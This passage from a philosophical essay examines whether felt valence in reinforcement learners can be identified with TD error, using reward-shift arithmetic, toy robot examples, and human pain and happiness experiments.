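All such changes, constant or not, leave the TD error the same once the learner has adjusted. Each value is then V(s) − Φ(s), and every Φ cancels in the formula for the error. For example, if the orchard has a potential of 2 and the shed a potential of 0, the first robot gets 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 for walking to the orchard and 3 − 2 = 1 for picking the apple, so it now gets less for the apple than for the walk. Its estimates settle at 19.47 for the shed and 18.53 for the orchard, and it still goes back and forth. On the day of the bare tree it gets −1, and its error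 is −1 + 0.9 × 19.47 − 18.53, which is again −2.

A designer can use the robot's original values as the potentials. Each adjusted reward then equals the original TD error, which is 0 for walking and picking an apple, and −0.95 for waiting. All the adjusted values are zero. Someone who thinks pleasure is reward and someone who thinks it is TD error would agree about this robot at every step, although they disagreed about the original one.

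### While the estimates adjust

The proof assumed that the values had already moved. Immediately after the shift they have not, and the error changes by the full c. How long this lasts can be worked out exactly for the simplest possible task. (This calculation is not taken from a published source, and neither are its extensions to other learners below.)

An agent has only one state and receives the same reward, r, at every step. Its estimate has settled at V = r/(1 − γ), so its error is zero. Then the reward rises to r + c. The first error is

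δ = r + c + γV − V = c.

The agent raises V by αδ. Since V appears in the error as −(1 − γ)V, the next error is smaller by α(1 − γ)δ. Each error is therefore the previous one multiplied by 1 − α(1 − γ), and they add up to

c/(α(1 − γ)).

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and c = 1, each error is 99% of the one before. The error takes 69 steps to fall to half its original size, and the errors sum to 100. For an agent with α = 0.01, the same increase in reward would produce a total of 1,000, because the agent takes ten times as long to adjust. If α is zero, the agent never adjusts and the error stays at c.

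The estimate has to rise by c/(1 − γ), and each error δ raises it by αδ, so the errors must add up to c/(α(1 − γ)). If the feeling is the adjustment αδ rather than the error δ, as Broekens's description of the intensity of emotions suggests, the total is c/(1 − γ), which in the example is 10 for both the fast learner and the slow one.

The same reasoning applies separately to each estimate a learner keeps. Suppose the designer of the first orchard robot subtracts 2 from all its rewards, and the robot has to keep going back and forth between the shed and the orchard. Each of its two estimates must fall by 20, so with α = 0.1 its errors add up to −200 in the shed and −200 in the orchard. If the designer had given it one estimate for the orchard in sunshine and another for the orchard in rain, the total for the orchard would be −400, although the robot would be doing the same things in the same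 places.

Reward centering shortens the adjustment. Suppose the one-state agent also keeps an estimate of its average reward and raises it by ηαδ at each step, where η sets how fast this estimate moves compared with V. The estimate and V then both adjust to the improvement, and the errors add up to c/(α(1 − γ + η)). With η = 1 and the other numbers as before, the total is about 9 instead of 100.

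A shift can also change what an agent does while it adjusts. Suppose the orchard robot uses Q-learning, always takes the action with the higher estimate and has settled on 19.47 for walking to the orchard and 18.53 for waiting. Its designer then subtracts 2 from every reward. The robot keeps walking, and each trip produces a negative prediction error that lowers the estimate for walking. The estimate for waiting stays at 18.53 because the robot hasn't tried it. After five trips, the estimate for walking has fallen to 18.48, so the robot stays in the shed. Waiting soon produces negative errors too, and the robot eventually goes back to picking apples. A year later, only an observer who had watched from the start could tell it from a robot whose rewards never changed.

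This helps to explain why Q-learning behaved so differently in Naik's five queues. The learner has to start with some estimates, and an estimate of zero is optimistic if every reward is negative and pessimistic if every reward is positive. An optimistic learner gets less than it estimated from whatever it tries, so it goes on to try something else, whereas a pessimistic learner gets more than it estimated and may stick with the first thing that works.

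Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives the extra rewards F makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ. When the extra reward is a constant c, Φ is −c/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward therefore produces the same TD errors at every step as leaving the rewards alone and lowering every initial estimate by 10.

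These starting points can matter a lot. Müller and Kudenko had an agent learn to cross a grid of 25 by 25 squares, using the best possible values as the potentials. The agent soon found a good route when its estimates started at 0, but it had not settled on one after 100,000 steps when they started at either −1 or 1.

### Tasks that end

Naik and colleagues describe an agent that gets −1 for every step it takes on a grid until it reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, so subtracting it makes every reward zero, and wandering is then as good as going straight to the goal. A larger shift makes longer routes better. If the designer adds 2 to each original reward, the total for a 3-step route changes from −3 to 3, and the total for an 8-step route from −8 to 8. De Asis and colleagues state the general rule that adding a large enough constant encourages an agent to delay the end, while subtracting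 a large enough constant encourages it to finish as quickly as possible.

The orchard robot can show the same thing. Suppose it has a third option in the shed, to take one last step with a reward of 1 and switch itself off for good. With the original rewards, going for apples is worth 19.47 and switching off is worth 1. With 2 subtracted from every reward, apples are worth −0.53 and switching off is worth −1, so the robot still goes for apples. With 3 subtracted, apples are worth −10.53 and switching off is worth −2, so it switches itself off.

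This happens because the shift changes every reward the robot gets while it is running, but not the zero it gets afterwards. De Asis and colleagues treat the end of a task as a state that the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero. To preserve the order of the policies, the designer has to shift those zeros too, which gives the final state a value of c/(1 − γ), or −30 when c = −3 and γ = 0.9. Switching off is then worth −2 + 0.9 × (−30) = −29, and going for apples is better by 18.47, the same margin as before the shift.

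In reward shaping, the potential of the final state must be zero. A plain reward shift breaks this condition because it gives every state the same nonzero potential. Müller and Kudenko note that Sun and colleagues' earlier paper on reward shifts left the condition out. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when a program learns the potentials as it goes, its designer has to impose the condition explicitly, because learning doesn't guarantee it.

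This limits Tomasik's argument about the pole-balancing program, and Long's claim that its training and behaviour would be the same under either set of rewards. If someone sets the pole up again after each fall and the program carries on, both are right. But suppose the task ends when the pole falls and the program doesn't discount future rewards. With a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, the program should balance it for as long as possible. If the designer subtracts 2 from each reward, the program gets −1 per step and should let the pole fall at once. Tomasik's general proof avoids this problem because it assumes the agent runs for a fixed number of steps.

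Even if the agent has no choice about when the task ends, a shift can change its errors. The formula for this follows directly from the definitions, although it is not quoted from a published source. Let the policy be fixed, let γ = 1, and let L(s) be the expected number of steps still to come from state s, with L = 0 at the end. Adding c to every reward raises each value by cL(s), so once the estimates have adjusted,

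δ_new = (r + c) + [V(s') + cL(s')] − [V(s) + cL(s)]

= δ + c(1 + L(s') − L(s)).

If the length of the task is fixed and known, each step reduces L by exactly 1, so the bracket is zero and the shift cancels. The shift doesn't cancel when a step gives new information about how long the task will last.

Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent's task ends with the next step (heads) or continues for ten more steps after it (tails). The expected number of steps is 1 + ½ × 10 = 6, so the bracket is 1 + 10 − 6 = 5 for tails and 1 + 0 − 6 = −5 for heads. Suppose also that all rewards were zero before the shift, so there was no error either way. With c = +1, continuing is better than expected, with an error of +5, and ending is worse than expected, with an error of −5. With c = −1, the signs are reversed. The agent behaves the same way in both versions because it has no choices to make.

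Over a whole episode, the changes add up to c times the difference between how long the episode lasted and how long the agent expected it to last when it began. This averages zero, so the shift doesn't change the total error on average. But the changes can be spread very unevenly within an episode. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending at every step, however long it has already lasted. L is then always 1,000, and every step that the agent survives changes the error by c(1 + 1,000 − 1,000) = c, the same amount as the reward. The last step changes the error by −999c, which on average offsets the earlier changes.

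Discounting makes all of these effects smaller, because the steps the agent might lose count for less. At γ = 0.9, the coin flip changes the error by 2.93c in either direction instead of 5c, and each step that the second agent survives changes it by less than 0.01c. For most purposes, an agent that looks only about ten steps ahead and will probably live for a thousand can be treated as if its task never ends.

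### Adding a pound to every payoff

Adding a constant affects the happiness equation differently from the TD error. Suppose researchers add £1 to every payoff in the gambling game, including the sure amounts and both outcomes of every gamble. The RPE term stays the same from the first trial, because the new amounts are on the screen. But CR rises by £1 whenever the player takes the sure amount, and EV rises by £1 whenever the player gambles. These effects follow from the equation but are not a published result.

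Each of these adds to predicted happiness, and the effects of successive trials accumulate until forgetting balances them. With the weights from the scanner experiment and φ = 0.61, predicted happiness eventually rises by 0.52/(1 − 0.61) = 1.33 standard deviations for someone who always takes the sure amount, and by 0.35/(1 − 0.61) = 0.90 for someone who always gambles. If a person's ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is 13 to 20 points on the slider. The rise is nearly complete after ten trials and lasts for the rest of the game.

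The equation can't correctly predict how happiness changes when a large constant is added to every payoff. With the average weights from the Leuven replication and φ = 0.81, adding €1 to every payoff would raise happiness by 32 points for someone who always gambles and by 74 for someone who always plays safe. A safe player who started at 60 would end up at 134 on a scale that stops at 100. Either the weights shrink when the payoffs grow, or people get used to the new payoffs.

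Players could get used to the extra pound in two ways. First, w0 could fall until the average rating returns to its old level. This can't cancel the shift exactly unless players always make the same kind of choice, because an extra pound has a weight of 0.52 on some trials and 0.35 on others. Second, players could compare each offer with a reference amount, m, which follows the usual payoff. The terms in the equation would then be CR − m and EV − m, and if m also rose by £1, the shift would cancel exactly. We should expect this if the two terms represent TD errors at the start of the trial, since a player who is used to better offers is less impressed by them.

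We can't tell from an ordinary session which of these happens, if either does, because a higher w0 can cancel out the effect of a higher reference amount, just as it could cancel out the effect of a higher dividing line in the car races. If CR and EV both had a weight of 0.45, raising w0 by about 0.58 standard deviations would offset a reference amount of 50p on every rating after the first few. The actual weights are not quite equal, so in principle the balance of safe choices and gambles gives some information about m, but a player who simply likes playing safe would produce the same kind of pattern.

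Even if we knew m for one session, we wouldn't know whether it changes with the payoffs. To find out, researchers have to change the payoffs, for example by adding 50p to each one from halfway through the game, and keep asking how happy people are. If nothing adapts, ratings should rise by about half a standard deviation and stay there. If w0 or m adapts, they should rise and then drift back. A second group should start with the higher payoffs and lose the 50p halfway, so that the researchers can separate the effect from any general drift in happiness over the session. All the payoffs should be gains, because people may react differently when a shift turns a loss into a gain. The researchers must not standardise the two halves separately, since this would remove the difference they are looking for.

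The original finding that happiness doesn't rise with earnings can't replace this experiment. Players' total earnings grew during the game, but the payoffs on offer were no better at the end than at the beginning, so players had no improvement in payoffs to get used to.

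## Does the account remove the zero-point problem or move it into the expectation?

A reward shift can change the sign of a robot's rewards without changing its behaviour or, in a continuing task, its settled TD errors. Anyone who thinks that feelings are TD errors can therefore argue as follows:

1. Whether an experience is good or bad cannot depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.
2. The sign of a reward depends on such a choice.
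3. The sign of a TD error does not, once the learner's estimates have settled.
4. So the TD error can supply the line between good and bad that reward cannot.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because other quantities can also supply such a line. One is the reward minus the average reward. The orchard robot gets 1 for walking to the orchard and 3 for picking an apple, so this quantity is −1 on the walk and +1 at the tree. A reward shift changes neither this quantity nor the TD error. But if the robot predicts its rewards accurately, its TD error is 0 at both steps.

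The best reason to prefer the error to the reward is that an error of zero leaves the learner's estimate unchanged. A learner changes its estimate by αδ, so a positive error raises the estimate and a negative error lowers it. Even if a programmer stored the error with its sign reversed or in different units, a pleasant surprise would still be whatever raises the estimate. In a continuing task, nothing comparable happens when the reward is zero.

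So zero error is a fact about the learner rather than the notation. But the error compares the outcome with an estimate, and that estimate may itself be arbitrary. Also, a point that is special for learning may not be special for feeling.

### A life measured from its first forecast

Suppose that a learner's estimates stay fixed, and add up its errors over two steps, discounting the later one:

δ₀ + γδ₁ = [r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)]

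= r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V(s₂) − V(s₀)

The estimate for the state in the middle cancels. The same happens at every later step, and the last estimate either shrinks to nothing through discounting or is zero because the task has ended. What remains is

Σ γ^t δ_t = G − V(s₀),

where G is the discounted total of the rewards that the agent actually received. Over a whole life, the errors add up to how much better things went than the agent forecast at the start.

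The orchard robot collects a discounted total of 19.47 if it starts in the shed and keeps going for apples. Its prediction errors add up to +9.47 if it first valued the shed at 10, and to −10.53 if it first valued the shed at 30. Its estimate for the orchard makes no difference to either total. If that estimate were far too high, every walk to the orchard would produce a positive error and every apple a negative one, and these would cancel.

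It isn't obvious that feelings should be discounted this way. The discount factor describes how much an agent cares now about later rewards, but an observer might want to count the agent's later feelings as much as its earlier ones. If all feelings count equally, the long-run average error per step is the average reward minus (1 − γ) times the average estimate. The robot's average reward is 2, so its average error is 2 − 0.1 × 10 = +1 if every estimate is fixed at 10, and 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1 if every estimate is fixed at 30. The total now depends on the estimates throughout the robot's life, which makes it even more sensitive to them.

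Real learners correct their estimates, but their starting estimates still affect the sum of their errors. With α = 0.1 and both estimates starting at 10, the orchard robot's undiscounted errors add up to +200 by the time the estimates settle. If both estimates had started at 30, the total would have been −200, even though the robot would have made the same journeys and picked the same apples.

Wiewiora's result about starting estimates implies that the robot that starts at 30 has the same error at every step as a robot that starts at 10 and has 2 subtracted from every reward. So a designer can make a robot's life better by choosing lower starting estimates, even though adding a constant to its rewards and waiting for it to adjust wouldn't. If the designer keeps every estimate fixed at zero, the discounted total of the errors is just G, and its sign is as arbitrary as the sign of reward.

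*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), a paper on teaching programs to defend computer networks, shows that the starting point matters in practice. Adding a constant to every reward meant that the programs' value estimates started much further from the correct values. The standard version of PPO, a common training method, sets a single shared limit on how much the estimates and the policy can change in one update. The large errors in the estimates used up this limit, and the programs learned badly.

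A defender can reply that a forecast is the agent's own view of its future, which can be right or wrong and which the agent acts on, rather than a label. Someone who expected to inherit a house and gets a clock is really disappointed, and assigning the clock a different number wouldn't change that. This reply is good for agents whose forecasts rest on experience, but poor for a new robot's first forecast, which is only a number that someone typed in.

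The formula also shows that the account correctly ranks agents with the same first forecast. The agent with the better life has a higher total of discounted errors, and the forecast determines only where zero falls on that scale. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a world with two states and γ = 0.5. Staying in the first state gives a reward of 0. Moving to the second gives −1, but the agent can then collect 2 at every step. An agent that starts with a very slightly negative estimate for moving never moves, and all its errors are zero. An agent that starts with a very slightly positive estimate moves, has an error of about −1, and then has errors of about +2. If its estimates stay fixed, its discounted errors add up to about 1, which is how much more discounted reward it collects than the agent that stays.

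### The agent that is always pleasantly surprised

Daswani and Leike point out that an agent could keep its happiness positive at every step by fixing its estimates below r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the smallest reward it can ever receive. This works if the estimate is the same number, v, in every state. The error is then

δ = r + γv − v = r − (1 − γ)v,

which is above zero whenever v is below r_min/(1 − γ). If the estimates vary, it can fail. For the orchard robot, r_min is 1 and the bound is 10. With the shed at 9 and the orchard at 0, both estimates are below the bound, but the walk to the orchard has an error of 1 + 0 − 9 = −8.

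With both estimates at 9, the robot has an error of +0.1 when it walks, +2.1 when it picks an apple, and +0.1 even at the bare tree. The error can be positive however bad the rewards are. An agent that receives −1,000 at every step has an error of +0.1 each time if its estimate stays at −10,001.

An optimist can be disappointed just as reliably. With both estimates fixed at 31, the orchard robot's errors are −2.1 on the walk and −0.1 at the tree. Suppose an engineer has programmed the robot's route, so that it goes back and forth whatever its estimates are. A robot with estimates of 9 and one with estimates of 31 would then do the same things and receive the same rewards, but every error would be positive in the first and negative in the second. This is the original puzzle about the two orchard robots again, with a constant in the estimates instead of the rewards.

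The hard-wired route avoids Daswani and Leike's objection that a pessimist acts badly. They also say that an agent that tries to maximise its happiness is no longer a reinforcement learner, which suggests a better answer, that these robots don't learn. The best argument for treating zero error as the neutral point was that learning doesn't change the estimate there. A robot with frozen estimates never changes them, whatever the error, so zero has no special role for it. A defender of the account can therefore say that the robot has no feelings to describe.

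But there is no sharp boundary between a frozen estimate and one that changes slowly. For an agent with one state, α = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, each error is 99.99% of the one before, so after 1,000 steps the error is still about 90% of its original size. If the agent lasts only that long, it learns at every step and is pleasantly surprised all its life. The defender has to accept that such a life is good, however small its rewards.

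### Three baselines, one lesson

Some agents learn without estimating values. In *policy-gradient* learning, an agent directly adjusts how likely it is to take each action. It usually subtracts a number, the *baseline*, from the reward first, and the choice of baseline doesn't change what it learns on average.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to pull lever A, which pays 1, or lever B, which pays 3. It stores a single number for how strongly it prefers B. After each pull, it changes this number by the reward minus the baseline, multiplied by a factor that depends on what it just did. With the usual formula for turning preferences into probabilities, the factor is +½ after B and −½ after A. (The table leaves out the learning rate, which multiplies every entry equally.)

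| Baseline | Change after A pays 1 | Change after B pays 3 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × (−½) = −0.5 | 3 × ½ = +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −1 × (−½) = +0.5 | 1 × ½ = +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −3 × (−½) = +1.5 | −1 × ½ = −0.5 | +0.5 |

The preference for B grows by 0.5 on average in each case, because the baseline's effect after A cancels its effect after B. But if valence were reward minus baseline, an agent with a baseline of 0 would enjoy both payments and an agent with a baseline of 4 would dislike both.

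The baseline that makes learning steadiest isn't always the expected payment. The table seems to support choosing 2 because it is the expected payment, since with that baseline every pull produces the same change in the agent, while the other two baselines make its progress erratic. But if the agent pulls B nine times in ten, it expects 2.8, and the factors become +0.1 after B and −0.9 after A. A baseline of 2.8 then gives changes of 0.02 and 1.62, while a baseline of 1.2 gives 0.18 after either lever. Both average 0.18. If the line between good and bad were set by efficient learning, it would be at 1.2 here, well below what the agent expects.

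A defender should therefore appeal to expectation rather than efficiency. An agent with a baseline of 4 subtracts 4 without expecting it, so the result is not a prediction error. This seems right, and it means that the lever example doesn't show the TD error's own zero to be arbitrary. But the example does show that an agent can learn to prefer better outcomes without any such zero, and the identity claim doesn't determine which of that agent's outcomes are good. This gap matters in practice because developers train language models with methods of this kind.

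One could instead locate the zero point by what a feeling makes an agent do. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin suggests that a valenced experience motivates an action that amounts to judging its object good or bad, such as continuing or stopping, pursuing or avoiding, approaching or withdrawing. Someone who finds that touching a bruise hurts stops touching it. Learning to repeat an action is only one of several such effects, and Butlin sees no reason to think that ongoing reinforcement learning is necessary, so this approach would also cover feelings from which nobody learns anything. But it doesn't easily avoid the baseline problem. With a baseline of 0, pulling either lever makes the agent more likely to pull that lever again, and with a baseline of 4 it makes the agent less likely to. Whether the agent learns to repeat or avoid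 what it just did therefore depends on a number that doesn't affect where its learning leads on average.

### Does zero error feel neutral?

Even if everyone agreed on the expectation, we would still need evidence that people feel neither good nor bad when their prediction error is zero. The gambling experiments don't provide it, because the level of the ratings comes from w0, not from the errors. Daswani and Leike's comparison with the smartphone data can't provide it either, because a correlation doesn't depend on the level of the ratings.

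Perhaps the baseline w0 reflects surprises outside the game, so that a player with a high baseline has had a better week than they expected. That might explain why one person's baseline changes over time. It is less convincing for people who are cheerful for years, since their expectations should have caught up. Paying £8 to someone who expects £10, as proposed, would be a more direct test.

In *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine*, Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002) come closest to a model that puts neutral feeling at zero error, a step they call a "crude assumption". They start from a learner that subtracts its average reward, r̄, and doesn't discount future rewards.

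They propose that quick changes in dopamine represent r + V(s') − V(s), while the slowly changing level of serotonin, another chemical messenger, represents r̄. A person's emotional reaction would then be the dopamine signal minus the serotonin signal.

Daw and colleagues give the example of a hungry person who receives grains of breakfast cereal at random moments and never gets full. Suppose a grain is worth 1 and arrives in one second out of ten on average. At first r̄ is 0, so a grain gives an error of +1. Once r̄ has risen to 0.1, a grain gives +0.9 and each second without one gives −0.1, so the errors cancel over time. When the cereal stops, every error is negative until r̄ falls back to 0. They use this to explain a pattern that the psychologists Solomon and Corbit described in 1974, in which pleasure peaks early, declines while the reward continues, and gives way to displeasure when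 it stops.

The model matches Solomon and Corbit's pattern well except in the middle. As the rewards continue, people's reported pleasure declines to a lower steady level but doesn't disappear, whereas the model's average error falls to zero. Perhaps people notice the rewards more than the gaps between them, but then their feelings are not simply the sum of the errors.

In this model, a reward shift leaves the signal unchanged only because r̄ is subtracted. Without r̄, the orchard robot's signal would be 1 + 1 = 2 on the walk and 3 − 1 = 2 at the tree, since the orchard is worth 1 more than the shed to this kind of learner. If the designer then subtracted 2 from every reward, the signal would be 0 at both steps. So if feeling followed only the part that Daw and colleagues assign to dopamine, a reward shift would change it by the full amount and the zero-point problem would return. Niv, Daw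 and colleagues (2006) similarly note in *Tonic dopamine* that these quick signals, added up over time, should equal the average reward, not zero.

In the brain, then, the zero point might fall where the dopamine and serotonin signals balance. Daw and colleagues allow each chemical its own scale and resting level, so equal amounts of the two would not mark the balance point. It would depend on how the cells that receive both signals respond to them. A newer mouse study, described in The Transmitter's *Dopamine gas pedal and serotonin brake team up to accelerate learning*, gives some support for the opposition between the two. Dopamine release in part of the brain rose when a mouse consumed a reward, while serotonin release fell. Dayan says in the article that the work "partially recapitulates" the 2002 proposal but raises many more questions. A rapid fall in serotonin at a reward doesn't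 show that its slower level tracks average reward, which the zero point would require.

### A reason to hurry

The average reward might also provide a zero that shows in behaviour. Niv and colleagues model a rat that chooses how fast to act as well as what to do. An action that takes τ seconds costs C/τ in effort, where C is a constant, so hurrying is expensive. But it also costs Rτ, where R is the rat's average net reward per second, because the rat could have been earning at that rate. This second cost is an *opportunity cost*. The two together are smallest when

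τ = √(C/R).

With C = 4, the best time is 2 seconds if R is 1, and 1 second if R is 4. As R approaches zero, the best time grows without limit, and if R is negative, slower is always better. So R = 0 seems to be a natural dividing line, because an animal has a reason to hurry only if it can expect reward from the time it saves.

In the model, the time spent on an action is worth nothing, because rewards arrive only when the action is complete. Suppose that every second brings an extra amount, c, whatever the rat is doing. The opportunity cost rises to (R + c)τ, but the rat also receives cτ while it acts. The two changes cancel, so the best time is still √(C/R), with R at its old value. The rat's speed therefore shows how much better it usually does than it does while acting, but not whether either is good. A man with a toothache may run to the pharmacy because the painkiller will take him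 from −10 a minute to −2. He gains 8 for each minute he saves, although he is in a bad state both before and after he takes it.

Hunger raises the same problem for the idea. Niv and colleagues use the model to explain why hungry rats do everything faster, even grooming. Food is worth more to a hungry rat, so its average reward is higher and its time is more valuable. It would be strange to conclude that hungry rats feel better than full ones. If hunger is also a constant discomfort, that discomfort doesn't affect the rat's speed, for the same reason that c doesn't.

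Dopamine may not carry this average. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested the idea on healthy people with two tasks that required effort, and found that manipulating dopamine changed how vigorously they responded, regardless of the opportunity cost. That counts against the proposed role of dopamine, but not against the mathematics of hurrying, which would be the same whatever carried the signal.

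### Going on or stopping

The other natural candidate for zero is the point at which an agent doesn't care whether its experience continues. Tomasik considers this in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* An agent that can end its own life would do so as soon as possible if its rewards were all negative, and would try to live as long as it could if they were positive. The sign of the reward therefore changes what such an agent does, as it does for the orchard robot that could switch itself off.

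Tomasik is not convinced. Pain and pleasure would still feel different to him if he knew exactly when he was going to die, so it seems wrong for the difference to depend on having a choice. He adds that a simple learner has no concept of death. Worse, as he says in a footnote, the result depends on the value the agent initially assigns to death. The agent can't learn a better value, since it learns nothing after it dies.

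This moves the arbitrary number into the value the agent assigns to stopping. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ expects the same reward, r, at every step forever and can stop at any time. Continuing is worth r/(1 − γ), so the agent prefers to continue whenever r is above (1 − γ) times the value of stopping. If that value is 0, it continues when r is above 0. If that value is −20 and γ is 0.9, it continues when r is above −2. Evolution favored animals that avoid death even when life is unpleasant, so an animal's efforts to stay alive may be weak evidence of how it feels.

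Setting the value of stopping at zero, because no more rewards follow, is a reasonable convention for a sum of rewards, and more than a convention for an agent that maximises that sum. But it fixes a zero for the whole future, not for a passing feeling. A patient having a tooth drilled can be in pain without wanting her life to end there. Similarly, the orchard robot at the bare tree has an error of −2 and a future worth 19.47, so its situation is bad by the first measure and well worth continuing by the second.

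The possibility of an ending also limits the argument for the TD error. In the coin-flip example, the constant affected the sign of the settled errors but not the agent's behaviour. The third step of the argument therefore fails for some agents that are certain to stop eventually, though discounting often makes the effect small.

### What the expectation can and cannot settle

For a learner that has settled into a task without an end, the account removes the zero-point problem in its original form, so nobody has to decide which of the two orchard robots has the reward scale with the true zero.

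If felt valence is a prediction error, it averages zero for a well-informed learner. This would be true both of a robot that collects apples every day and of a robot that receives a mild electric shock every day, provided that each has learned what to expect. The account distinguishes moments that go better than forecast from moments that go worse, but it gives no basis for calling one of these lives good and the other bad. This is hard to accept for the shocks, and a defender who accepts it has to explain why fully expected pain still hurts.

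A learner's errors can stay positive or negative for a long time only if its forecast is wrong or it learns unevenly from good and bad surprises. In those cases, the account does imply that the learner's life feels good or bad overall, but which one depends on where the forecast started and how quickly it changes. These may be real facts about an animal's history and brain, but in a program they are settings that a designer can choose as freely as the constant in the reward.

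## Can a fully expected experience still feel good or bad?

People who have had a toothache for a week know how it will feel tomorrow morning. If valence is TD error, tomorrow's ache should not feel bad, because it will be no worse than they expected. The bad feeling should have come earlier, perhaps when the dentist said there were no appointments until Monday. The blog post *Do reinforcement learning systems feel pain or pleasure?* (2016) objects more generally that a pain or pleasure doesn't go away because someone fully predicted it, and that anticipation may even intensify it. People can also enjoy something completely expected without learning anything new.

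### A light and a shock

Suppose a light comes on and, after a short pause, a learner gets a shock with a reward of −10. The learner doesn't discount, and its learning rate is 0.5. The light comes on so rarely that the learner's estimate before the light stays at about zero. It keeps one estimate for the light and another for the pause, both starting at 0. Its errors are as follows.

| Trial | Light comes on | Pause begins | Shock arrives |
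|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 2 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 3 | −2.5 | −5 | −2.5 |
| 4 | −5 | −3.75 | −1.25 |
| After many trials | −10 | 0 | 0 |

After the first shock, the estimate for the pause falls to −5, so on the second trial the start of the pause produces a negative error and the shock is only half as surprising. The errors in each row add up to −10, so learning moves the error to the light without reducing the total. If the light came on at eight every evening, the learner would come to expect that too, and the errors would vanish.

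It is plausible that the light feels bad. But the account also implies that someone who is certain of a shock feels neutral while waiting for it and while it happens, because the prediction error is zero at both times, and this is harder to believe. Broekens explains fear as a prediction error that arises in imagination, but this doesn't help much with the wait, because imagining a shock that the estimate already includes should not lower the estimate further.

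### When moderate pain feels pleasant

The best evidence that expectations can change the sign of a feeling comes from pain. Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of context*, applied heat to the arms of 16 healthy volunteers in two sessions of 24 trials. In one session, the screen announced a warm stimulus. Half the time the volunteers got harmless warmth, and half the time an upward arrow replaced the announcement and they got moderately painful heat. In the other session, the screen announced intense pain. Half the time they got it, and half the time a downward arrow appeared and they got the same moderately painful heat.

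People answered two questions, "How did you feel about this outcome?" and "What did this sensation feel like?" Both scales had a clearly marked neutral point, which the gambling experiments lacked. The table gives the average ratings, from −5 to +5.

| Heat | Outcome | Sensation |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth (alternative: moderate pain) | +2.6 | +2.6 |
| Moderate pain (alternative: warmth) | −0.8 | −1.2 |
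| Moderate pain (alternative: intense pain) | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| Intense pain (alternative: moderate pain) | −2.6 | −4.0 |

The same temperature felt bad when the alternative was warmth and good when the alternative was worse pain. In the second case, people also sweated less and two brain regions that respond to pain were less active, so they were probably not just describing the same feeling more favorably.

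The ratings allow a stricter test of the identity claim. The two outcomes in a session were equally likely, so the prediction errors of someone who knows this should average zero, and if felt valence is prediction error, so should their ratings. The outcome ratings come close in the intense-pain session, averaging −0.15, but they average +0.9 in the warm session. The sensation ratings average −1.45 in the intense-pain session and +0.7 in the warm session. People therefore felt better overall in the session with less pain, although they knew what each session would be like. They also reported more dread when intense pain was announced (5.7) than when warmth was (2.7), even though every trial in the intense-pain session began with that announcement, so it was hardly a surprise.

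Leknes and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effect of expectation from the effect of the range of possible outcomes. Their scales also couldn't record mixed feelings. After the sessions, people rated the pain intensity of the "pleasant" moderate heat at 3.4 on average, lower than the 5.3 they gave it in the other session but well above the 1.0 they gave to warmth. Some of them may have felt both pain and relief, and reported the net feeling.

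The experiment doesn't show what a fully expected pain feels like, because the arrow appeared just as the heat began. If the arrow appeared ten seconds earlier, people could feel relieved before the heat began, and the heat would not surprise them. If the identity claim is right, they would then rate the heat itself as neutral in both sessions. If they still found moderate pain unpleasant, the relief in the original experiment was a response to the arrow rather than to the heat.

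### When pain moves towards the forecast

Placebo research, including the remifentanil experiment that Berg cites, seems to show the opposite effect. *Placebo and nocebo effects on pain* (Zamfira, Fassina and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, describes pain as an inference that combines the signal from the body with what the brain expects. A more precise expectation gets more weight, which moves the felt pain closer to it.

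For example, suppose the signal corresponds to a pain of 6 out of 10 and the brain gives a quarter of the weight to its forecast. A forecast of 2 produces a felt pain of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5, while a forecast of 10 produces a felt pain of 7. The prediction errors have the opposite order, because the signal is 4 points worse than the first forecast and 4 points better than the second.

The review also reports that drugs relieve symptoms much less when doctors give them without the patient's knowledge. If feeling were prediction error, unannounced relief should feel better when it arrives than relief the patient expected. The announcement itself could feel good, but that doesn't explain why the patient has less pain afterwards.

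In *How the magnitude and precision of pain predictions shape pain experiences*, Derksen, Konttinen and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in the same people. In their first study, 30 people saw a prediction, from "No pain" to "Very high pain", before each electric stimulus. They knew some of the predictions were wrong. Afterwards they rated how much the stimulus hurt and how disappointed or relieved they were.

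A very painful shock hurt less after the words "Moderate pain" than after "Very high pain" (by 0.93 standard deviations), but it disappointed people more (by 1.09). A moderate shock hurt more after "Very high pain" than after "Moderate pain" (by 0.58), and it relieved people more (by 1.41).

People seem to use an expectation both as evidence about what they are feeling, which brings the pain closer to the forecast, and as a standard for judging the outcome, which moves their judgement away from it. This may also explain why the moderate heat in Leknes's experiment didn't hurt more when people had been expecting intense pain. The arrow correctly showed them what they were getting, so the old forecast was no longer useful as evidence, but they could still compare the heat with it.

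A defender of the identity claim can say that valence lies in the relief or disappointment, while the pain rating measures only intensity. But if a patient's displeasure were only the prediction error, dentists could reduce it by warning of agony before every injection (ignoring how the warning itself feels). Derksen and colleagues instead recommend accurate predictions, since exaggerated ones tend to increase the pain and reassuring ones lead to disappointment. The words "relieved" and "disappointed" also prompt people to compare the shock with what they expected, so this scale may be a poor measure of whether a shock feels bad in itself.

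Very painful shocks disappointed people whatever the prediction, even when it was correct. After the prediction "Very high pain", the shock was very painful only six times out of nine, and the average was 5.8 on a scale where very high pain is 8. A correctly predicted very painful shock was therefore worse than the average shock after that prediction, so people had some reason to hope for less. This weakens the support that the result seems to give the objection.

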